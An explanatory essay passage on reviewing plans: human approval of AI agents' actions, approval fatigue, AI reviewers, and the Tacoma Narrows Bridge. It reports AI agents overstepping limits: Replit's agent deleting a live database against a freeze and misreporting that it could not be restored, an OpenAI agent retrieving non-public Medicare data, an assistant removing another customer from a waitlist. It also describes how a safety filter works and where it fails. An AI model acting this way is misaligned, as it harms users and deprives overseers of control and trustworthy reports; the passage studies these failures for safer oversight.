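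Writing about other possible outcomes may reduce hindsight bias more than imagining them. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in the more successful experiments, people had to state reasons why other outcomes could have occurred, or list facts that supported them. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

One small study had more encouraging results with simple instructions. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked 52 psychology students and 49 professionals to assess the risk that a convicted murderer would reoffend after his release. Students who knew he had later committed a violent offence rated the risk higher, but an instruction to disregard this was effective against the bias. The professionals showed no significant bias, but with only 13 to 22 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate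 effect.

The surest remedy for hindsight bias is to withhold the outcome from the people judging. This is difficult in court, where jurors can infer from the trial itself that something went wrong, but a company could do it with its own design reviews. A panel could grade a random sample of old reviews, including those of successful projects, before learning how the projects turned out. The panel might also find poor reviews of designs that have not failed yet.

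## People approving the plans of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using files, programs and websites. The person who set the task often has to approve what the agent proposes, which is a form of plan review with very little time for each decision. A spacecraft design goes through a few formal reviews, whereas a programmer working with an agent may have to approve dozens of actions a day, usually alone and in the middle of other work.

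### Plans, permissions and filters

In plan approval, the agent writes out the steps it intends to take and starts once the user accepts them. In action-by-action approval, it asks permission before each command or file change. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. With a filter, software allows routine actions and either blocks risky ones or refers them to the user.

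Many products combine several safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and declines some high-risk tasks. With Amazon's Bedrock Agents, the user can either approve an action or take over and change its details.

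Claude Code's filter, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit its current project without a check. A second AI model checks most other actions, such as commands that affect other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect its decision. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

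### Moving a shop's database

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to move the order database to a new server. The agent proposes to back up the old database, copy it to the new server, check that the two match, switch the website over, and delete the old database. The plan looks sensible, and the owner accepts it.

The plan does not show the state of the live system. Customers keep ordering while the agent copies the data. If the copy takes 40 minutes and the shop receives three orders a minute, the new database will lack up to 120 orders. The check will still pass if the agent compares the copy with a count it made at the start. The last step then deletes the only record of those orders, because the backup is older than the copy.

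The plan also omits the exact commands. The command for "Delete the old database" has to name a server, and if both servers hold a database called "shop", naming the wrong one deletes the new copy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in an argument (a detail, such as a name or number, that the agent supplies to a command).

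The owner also does not learn what the agent will do if a step fails. If the disk fills up during the backup, the agent might ask for help, delete older backups to make room, or carry on without a backup.

| Fault | Plan approval | Action-by-action approval | Filter like Claude Code's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders arrive during the copy | Not visible | Not visible; the copy command looks normal | Not visible; the filter does not see the data |
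| Delete command names the wrong server | Not visible | Visible, perhaps in the 60th request | May block it, or may treat the owner's request as permission |
| Agent deletes older backups to make room | Not in the plan | Visible | Likely to block it as irreversible |

None of the three methods reveals the missing orders, although the owner could have prevented the problem by asking what would happen to new orders during the copy. The owner could also have changed the last step to "keep the old database for a month", which would have given time to recover from many faults, including ones nobody had thought of.

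### Do people notice a flawed plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed. One group could edit the plans, another could correct each action as the agent worked, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The researchers counted a judgment as correct if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 out of 5 or distrusted one that scored less.

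| Task | Score of the agent's plan | Correct judgments (range across the four groups) | Average score in the two groups that could edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 11–27% | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 11–21% | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 3–10% | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 80–97% | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 82–90% | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 4.7 and 4.6 |

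On average, participants judged half the plans correctly, which is about what they would have scored by trusting all six.

Some of that trust was reasonable, because the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time without human help, despite the flaw in its plan. The currency task is a cleaner test, because the agent never completed it unless somebody split a step in the plan. That step contained both exchanges, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Although a tutorial had explained this rule, at most 27% of any group judged the plan correctly, and letting people edit it raised the success rate only from zero to between 10% and 13%.

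Editing also damaged good plans. The agent set the alarms correctly for 89% to 95% of participants who could not edit the plan, but for only 75% to 82% of those who could.

Of 717 runs with a top-scoring plan, 235 still produced a wrong result. In nearly half of those, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, like the server name in the shop example. On the Japan task, the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when nobody could correct its actions, and 22% to 23% when participants could.

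The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which current models far surpass, so its error rates are out of date. The finding about people's trust is probably more durable, because a better model's flawed plans are likely to look at least as convincing. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

People have similar trouble with finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. When participants missed the silent defects, they were often still highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect and misread it. In the shop example, a generic check would be whether the website loads, and a better check would be to look up an order that a customer placed during the copy.

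Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily help them catch errors. In one of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a detailed display of an agent's steps, with summaries, still missed small errors that had large effects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so developers' records of real use are a valuable addition.

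### 97 approvals in every 100 requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would approve too, so a high rate does not prove that people are careless. The rate could also reflect approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

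Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people catch dangerous requests. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, but approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

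| | Filter blocked the command | Filter allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the filter's would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss about 60% of them.

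Many users had already stopped reviewing every action. By June 2026, about half the users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic responded by making the filter the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* takes a similar approach, using the filter for all his own coding but checking each of Claude's code review comments before it goes to another team.

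The filter also makes mistakes. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it allowed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could take a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Clearer instructions from the user could help to prevent this kind of mistake.

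### Had anyone approved the harmful step?

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from users' descriptions, deleted data from a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr. Lemkin had not approved the deletion and had ordered a freeze on changes. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

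But both of Lemkin's safeguards were written instructions, and nothing physically separated the agent from the live data. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. It also wrote that it had "panicked", although a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for undoing changes, and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most because, like the interlocks on the Therac-20, it doesn't depend on the software following instructions.

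The second incident involved an OpenAI agent and a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in parliament. In June 2026 the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI later told the site's operator, Services Australia, that the agent had also created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

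OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The task is the only thing that anyone is known to have approved. A plan to collect published figures on medical spending would have looked harmless. To foresee the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask what the agent would do if the figures were not public.

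People could not have approved each action at this scale. OpenAI found the incident when it looked back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Spending one second on each of a billion runs would take a person almost 32 years. Before an agent starts work like this, developers need to limit which systems it can reach. They also need to detect problems sooner. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened, and did not notify Services Australia until 10 September. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the same review found unexpected activity on US government sites, where OpenAI's agents had accessed public information.

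In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. According to ASD (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. If the assistant had asked, the user could have refused. But the user stood to gain from the removal, and the other customer would have had no say either way.

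Harmful steps often come when an agent runs into an obstacle. The Medicare agent changed its target after it couldn't get the first agency's data. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website, but the filter blocked it. In another case, the filter stopped commands that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. A plan usually describes what the agent will do if everything works, so reviewers should also ask what it will do when a step fails. For most steps that affect other people or can't be undone, the agent should stop and ask.

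### Is this normalization of deviance?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Diane Vaughan's term to organisations that come to trust unreliable AI systems too much. He is most worried about attackers, who can exploit that trust by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, shares the concern and wonders whether anyone will care until an attack causes serious economic harm.

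The figures from Claude Code partly support Rehberger. The share of users with automatic approval rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and testers became less careful as a session went on. In both cases, a run of harmless actions may have made people more willing to approve the next one.

NASA's engineers had seen damage that the shuttle's design did not allow, and they formally accepted it. A user who approves a hundredth harmless command has usually seen no damage, so fatigue better describes their case. Asking for approval less often, and only for more important actions, should reduce fatigue, but it will not help an organisation that has seen its agents exceed their permissions and accepted it. That organisation has to go back to its original requirement and justify each exception again.

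The way developers judge a new safeguard is a closer parallel to how NASA judged damage to the shuttle's seals. Anthropic tested whether its filter was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Permission requests are meant to make a person consider each risky action, and Anthropic had written earlier that for someone who does this carefully, the filter is "arguably a regression". The average user is still a fair comparison if few users are careful. But developers may then require the next safeguard only to match this one, just as NASA accepted each new sign of seal damage if it resembled the last. A developer could avoid this by setting a maximum rate of missed dangerous actions in advance and holding every later version to it.

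The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes another OpenAI incident, in which the company's models attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as a "normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow used that term for an accident that a complex, tightly connected system will eventually produce even when people follow the rules. In such systems, better habits among approvers will not be enough, and developers also have to limit how much damage an agent can do.

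### What plan approval does well

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, though some who reject them have probably just changed their minds, and the figure does not show that users catch hidden faults. Users see a plan once, before the work begins, and it describes the task in terms they can compare with what they wanted. The shop's owner may not understand a copy command but will notice if the plan is to move the wrong database.

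Catching a misunderstanding at this stage also takes little time. If a plan takes two minutes to read and a misunderstood task wastes an hour, reading every plan saves time as long as it prevents more than one such mistake in 30 tasks. The benefit is much larger if the agent would have deleted something.

Approval also helps settle who is responsible. The *Singapore Consensus* describes designs in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. With such a record, an investigator can tell whether the user approved a deletion or the agent departed from the plan. It would be fair to hold the shop's owner responsible for agreeing to delete the old database, but not for a wrong server name that the plan never showed. Approval does even less to settle responsibility when the approver could not understand the plan.

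An agent can still ask questions after a person approves its plan. The *Singapore Consensus* notes Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. The shop's agent could work through the approved plan on its own but ask before it switches the website over, deletes anything, or does something the plan does not mention. Each request should give the exact command, the current number of orders in each database, and a way to undo the step. The owner would then make two or three decisions instead of 60, and the order counts would show that the copy was incomplete before the agent deleted the original.

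## AI systems as reviewers of plans

Before accepting the agent's plan, the owner of the online shop could ask a second AI model to review it. The model would read the plan in seconds, without the fatigue a human reviewer might feel after fifty plans. But it might overlook orders that arrive during the copy, because the plan does not mention them. AI reviewers have been most clearly successful at finding flaws in the document itself. The five kinds of failure that appear only in execution depend on something outside the document, such as a hurried operator or an eighth server.

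### HAWK: a flaw on paper

HAWK is a digital signature method designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge a signature. A team including Leiden researchers developed it, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and NIST was considering it as a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review when the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

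HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could attack the scheme. They had not settled whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that could be found efficiently, and the model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of an attack from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

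The expert reviewers could have found the symmetry from the published specification, without building or running anything. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this type of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

Finding the flaw took several copies of the model working together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, Claude's first runs ended with messages such as "there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An AI reviewer that reports no problems may therefore have barely searched, so the person relying on it should ask what it tried.

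Confirming a finding can also take longer than making it. Anthropic's researchers could confirm the HAWK attack by running it. The AES attack needs far too much data to run, so two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct, though the model had devised it in a week.

### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents produced about 43 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

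Translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial was in the proof of a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, replaced the faulty argument with a different proof of the same result. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the original proof was wrong.

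Expert readers had missed these errors for decades. One likely reason is that a mathematician fills a small gap in a proof with what the writer probably meant, whereas Lean rejects the step. People reviewing a plan fill gaps the same way. Someone who reads "copy the database" will probably assume the copy includes everything.

### What a formal proof about a plan establishes

Engineers can also write formal proofs about programs and plans. They describe the system precisely, state the property they want, and have a computer check that the property follows from the description. The proof covers every case the description allows, including rare ones that a tester would probably miss. On the Therac-25, for example, an attempt to prove that the machine always checked the turntable would have failed if the description limited the program's counter to one byte, because the machine skipped the check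 on every 256th pass. If the description had let the counter grow without limit, the proof would have succeeded, but the real machine would still have skipped the check.

The shop's plan has the same problem. Let O be the number of orders in the old database when the copy begins, and A the number that arrive during the copy. Once the agent has deleted the old database:

orders placed = O + A

orders kept = O

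The plan loses no orders only if A is zero. If the description leaves out the customers, it has no A, and the computer would correctly accept a proof that the plan loses no orders. If the description includes them, the proof fails at the step that deletes the old database, so the owner knows where to look. The result is certain only for the shop as described, so someone who knows the shop has to judge whether the description is complete.

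A formal proof can also establish the wrong property. For example, "every order in the new database was in the old one" is true even if the new database is empty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, includes a line of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Anyone relying on a formal proof should therefore read the statement it proves, even if they don't read the proof.

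### Hazard lists from language models

A computer cannot check a list of hazards in this way, because many hazards come from things that nobody has described. Researchers instead ask experts to grade a model's list or compare it with one that experts wrote.

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of the software, which listed 68 and 290 failures. Team members then used four language models to look for more, which produced 190 candidates. The team rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, leaving 79 failures that the earlier analyses had not listed.

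Only three of the 79 failures scored above the threshold for high risk. All three concerned people rather than software: staff skip a quality check because they think the program has done it, leave responsibility to a colleague, or never assign anyone to check the outlines that the program draws on the scan. Language models can therefore suggest failures that come from how people use a design. The first resembles one that experts had already listed, though Nair and colleagues argue that it has a different cause.

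The researchers removed failures that experts already knew about and do not report how many of the earlier 290 the models had found. The study therefore measures what the models added but not what they missed. Two groups of users in South Africa found several of the new risks plausible, but most had not occurred in their own work.

The models ranked the failures poorly. Their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 for the experts. For two failures picked at random, the models and the experts would agree on which was riskier about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Human teams also disagree, as the two antibiotic teams did, so the experts' ranking is not a firm standard.

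Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, tested four models on a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant's diagram and asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow or pressure were too high, too low or absent. The models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. A worksheet can evidently use the right terms and still describe events that make no sense in the plant. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet. At those rates, only 6 to 13 of them would be valid, and an engineer would have to discard the rest. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures for staff to follow, not changes to the plant.

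Results for STPA depend on who grades them. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), reviewers judged 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions a model listed (78%) to be correct and useful, and 5 to be incorrect. They also accepted 49 of 50 scenarios for how losses could occur. The system was an aircraft's automatic brake, but the first two scenarios were an autopilot failure and a broken wing. Since the reviewers rejected only one scenario, they must have counted at least one of these as useful. The example came from the published STPA handbook, which may have been in the model's training data.

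Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a related method alone. They found that both models failed to use systems thinking or to build on their own earlier answers. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, also found ChatGPT too unreliable to do STPA without human help, but thought it might do better than experts if people designed the process carefully. Today's models are much stronger than those in most of these studies, so the error rates are probably out of date.

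A test of newer models also found poor judgment of risk. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, cases from a set of 3,000 that car safety engineers had analysed. In every case, a car produces driving force when it should not. The models were very good at naming who was in danger but poor at assigning each case a risk class, which depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could avoid the accident. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally, the best model scored 0.261. A few fixed rules about speed, distance and road type scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions.

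When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of risky cases that the models placed in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Some of the low scores may reflect the engineers' own conventions. For example, Wu and colleagues fault a model for leaving out that the road ran downhill, but their summary of the scenario does not mention a slope.

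### Hazards that need two things at once

Checking the 44,550 double failures of a machine with 100 parts would take an analyst about 19 weeks, but a model could do it in a day. At an assumed one cent per check, the total would be about $450. But if the model wrongly flagged 5% of the double failures as dangerous, an engineer would have more than 2,200 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that would take about nine weeks, so the model would save at most about half the work.

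Models may also fail to consider combinations unless someone asks about them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five models readings from several sensors. The models nearly always noticed when one reading passed its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still below its own limit. An FMEA can lead to the same mistake when it treats each failure as the only one. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4o, and whether several high readings are dangerous depends on the plant. It is safer to ask the model what could happen if two given readings rose together.

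An AI reviewer could be more useful for failures where people carry out something other than what they approved. If Knight Capital had given a model access to its eight servers, the model could have compared the code on each with the approved version. An ordinary program could do this too, but a model could also compare less structured records, such as a building's drawings and a contractor's e-mail about using bolts instead of welds, provided it has access to both.

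### Rehearsing the plan on a copy

Reviewers can also have the agent carry out its plan in a simulated environment before it works on the real one. The shop's owner could make a copy of the server, let the agent move the database on that copy, and record every command. This would expose a command that names the wrong server or an agent that deletes old backups to make room. It would reveal the missing orders only if the simulation also placed new orders while the agent was copying the database, for example by replaying last Tuesday's orders at their original times.

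OpenAI's simulation of conversations predicted the direction of most large changes in a new model's behaviour but underestimated the rate of one fault by a factor of about 20. It forecast average rates over many conversations, which is a different problem from predicting what one agent will do with one plan, especially if the agent would act differently on a second attempt. If the owner runs the rehearsal ten times, a harmful action that occurs in 1 run out of 20 still has about a 60% chance of never appearing.

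### Nine reviewers, two votes

Adding AI reviewers can make a missed flaw much less likely if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each of nine such reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all nine miss it is 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less varied than it looks. Using a different type of AI does not necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically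 to make judgments went wrong in the same places.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much independent judgment as two, and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. If reviewers each miss 30% of flaws independently, the chance that all of them miss a given flaw is 9% for two reviewers and about 0.002% for nine. Agreement among the nine models is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models share a consistent mistake, checking their answers for contradictions will not reveal it. It proposes examining the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while working, which can reveal some of these shared errors.

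How people combine the models' answers also matters. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Voting is a poor method for plan review because it can discard a real flaw that only one reviewer spotted. If the copies of Claude working on HAWK had voted early on, they might have dropped the idea that broke it. Collecting every concern and checking each one works better, although it also collects every model's false alarms.

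Human reviewers may add more variety than another model would. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. But if the AI finds only hazards that the person also finds, they still miss 20%.

Engineers can do a worse review if they see an AI's draft before writing their own. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from the AI's draft spend most of their effort checking what it contains instead of looking for what it leaves out. They may also drop a concern of their own because the AI did not raise it. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort, but did not measure this. With little extra work, engineers can counter both problems by listing their own concerns before they see the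 AI's, then merging the two lists.

### A fair test

Asking a model to find the flaw in the Challenger's booster joint or the Therac-25's software is a weak test of how well it reviews designs, because its training data almost certainly includes accounts of these accidents. Removing the names may not help, since details such as two rubber rings and a freezing launch pad make the case easy to identify.

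A fair test would use failures that happened after the model's training data ended. The organisers would supply only the original documents and mix in designs that worked, as in a blind test of human reviewers. They would also block the model's access to the web and decide in advance what counts as finding the fault, so that a vague answer such as "the software may behave unexpectedly" would not count. Human reviewers would get the same documents.

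To count false alarms, a test must include designs that worked. Suppose a test has 100 designs, 10 of which later failed, and checking each concern costs $2,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised about the 10 failed designs | 30 | 8 |
| Faults found | 6 | 4 |
| Concerns raised about the 90 sound designs | 270 | 12 |
| Cost of checking every concern | $600,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost per fault found | $100,000 | $10,000 |

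Model A finds two more faults, but finding them costs an extra $560,000 across all 100 designs. That may be worth paying for an aircraft but not for a website. Model A looks better on the failed designs alone, because there it raises only 22 more concerns to find those two faults.

The studies of FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and car safety do not meet these conditions, because they compared models with experts' lists or opinions rather than with failures that later occurred. The HAWK result comes closer. Nobody knew about the flaw, so the model could not have read about it, and running the attack proved the flaw was real. But Anthropic does not report how many sound schemes its models examined or how many of their proposed attacks were wrong, so the result does not give a success rate.

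Organisers of a fair test of AI reviewers would struggle to find enough cases. Siddique notes that companies usually keep their incident records private because of liability and commercial secrecy. Investigations can also take years, by which time newer models' training data may include reports of the accident. Organisers could instead have a model review designs now, store its answers and compare them with what happens later. It would be wrong to do this for a bridge, because they might be withholding a correct warning. Routine software changes are more suitable, because a company makes thousands of them, staged rollout limits the harm, and many faults appear within days.

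## Plans without precedent, from the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to superhuman planners

A company that makes thousands of software changes a year knows roughly how often they fail, so it has some idea of the risk of a change even when reviewers barely understood it. Unusual designs have a shorter track record, and the first design of its kind has none. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was far narrower for its length than any earlier suspension bridge. Several engineers reviewed and accepted the design in 1938. The bridge opened on 4 July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 miles per hour.

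### How much a record can tell a reviewer

If 500 similar bridges have each stood for 50 years, the chance that the next one will fall within 50 years is probably below about 0.6%. The arithmetic is the same as for staged rollouts. At a failure rate of 0.6%, the chance of 500 successes in a row would be only about 5%. With fewer precedents, the limit rises and soon becomes too high to be useful.

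| Similar designs, none of which failed | The failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | No limit |

A design without precedents may still be safe, but reviewers then have only calculations and tests to go on.

Reviewers also have to decide which designs count as similar. In 1938 a reviewer could have compared the Tacoma design with the large suspension bridges of the previous 30 years, which had stood. The design would have looked much worse compared with older bridges that had light, flexible decks. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* lists ten suspension bridges that collapsed or were seriously damaged in windstorms between 1818 and 1889. It was also unclear what to compare Citicorp Center with, because its frame was unusual.

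### A ratio of 1 to 72

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, first designed the bridge with a conventional truss 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck, at an estimated cost of $11 million. The federal agency helping to pay for it wanted a cheaper design. Leon Moisseiff, a prominent New York bridge engineer, offered one for about $7 million, with a longer span and solid girders only 8 feet deep.

| Bridge | Opened | Centre span (feet) | Width to span | Depth of truss or girder (feet) |
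|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 | 1:33 | No truss at first |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 1:47 | 25 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 1:31 | 11 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 1:72 | 8 |

Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, in which the cables and the deck carry loads together. The weight of a long bridge pulls its cables tight, which makes them hard to distort, so the deck needs less stiffening. The theory treated wind as a steady sideways push.

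Three engineers reviewed the design for the state in August 1938, and Griggs (2022) quotes their report in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They acknowledged that the narrow width was without precedent but wrote that it "should give no concern", because the only limit was how far the bridge could move sideways without alarming drivers. They thought the span could safely be even longer.

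The reviewers cited the George Washington Bridge as a precedent because it had no stiffening truss. But according to Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn’t Collapse*, its deck weighed about 31,590 pounds per foot, five and a half times the 5,700 at Tacoma, and that weight kept it steady in the wind.

Theodore Condron, an engineer advising the state's bridge authority, was more doubtful. He admitted he was not qualified to check a long suspension bridge, but its narrowness bothered him. He travelled to the University of California to consult a professor who had tested models of such bridges, and the professor was reasonably confident that the sideways movement would not trouble drivers. Condron also wrote that he hesitated to criticise someone of Moisseiff's ability and reputation. He called the design "probably technically sound notwithstanding its narrowness" and recommended that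 the authority consider widening it. The authority kept Moisseiff's dimensions.

Condron was right to be suspicious, but his remedy might not have saved the bridge. He suggested a roadway of 30 feet instead of 26. If the cables had moved apart by the same 4 feet, the ratio would have been about 1:65. Eldridge's original design had a ratio of 1:67, and engineers who have studied it believe it would have survived because of its deep truss. Condron had noticed the design's most obvious oddity, its narrowness, but the shallow, light deck probably mattered more.

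### Four months of warning

The deck moved noticeably in the wind while workers were still building it, and Moisseiff assured the contractors that this was not a problem. A federal field engineer, David Glenn, refused to sign the acceptance because he thought the design had faults, but his superiors overruled him. Once the bridge opened, waves ran along the deck, and drivers saw the cars ahead disappear behind the crests. Even Eldridge told a newspaper that the motion did not affect the bridge's safety.

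Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, tested a 54-foot model and recommended covering the flat sides of the girders with rounded shapes to deflect the wind. The authority had ordered the steel when a cable band slipped at the middle of the bridge on 7 November. The deck stopped rising and falling evenly and began to twist, by up to 45 degrees each way. About an hour later it fell into the water. All the people on the bridge escaped, but a dog died.

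*Still Twisting* (Petroski, 1991) describes Farquharson's wind-tunnel results, in which the up-and-down waves stopped growing as the wind rose but the twisting kept growing. The earlier months of waves without damage were therefore weak evidence that the bridge could survive twisting.

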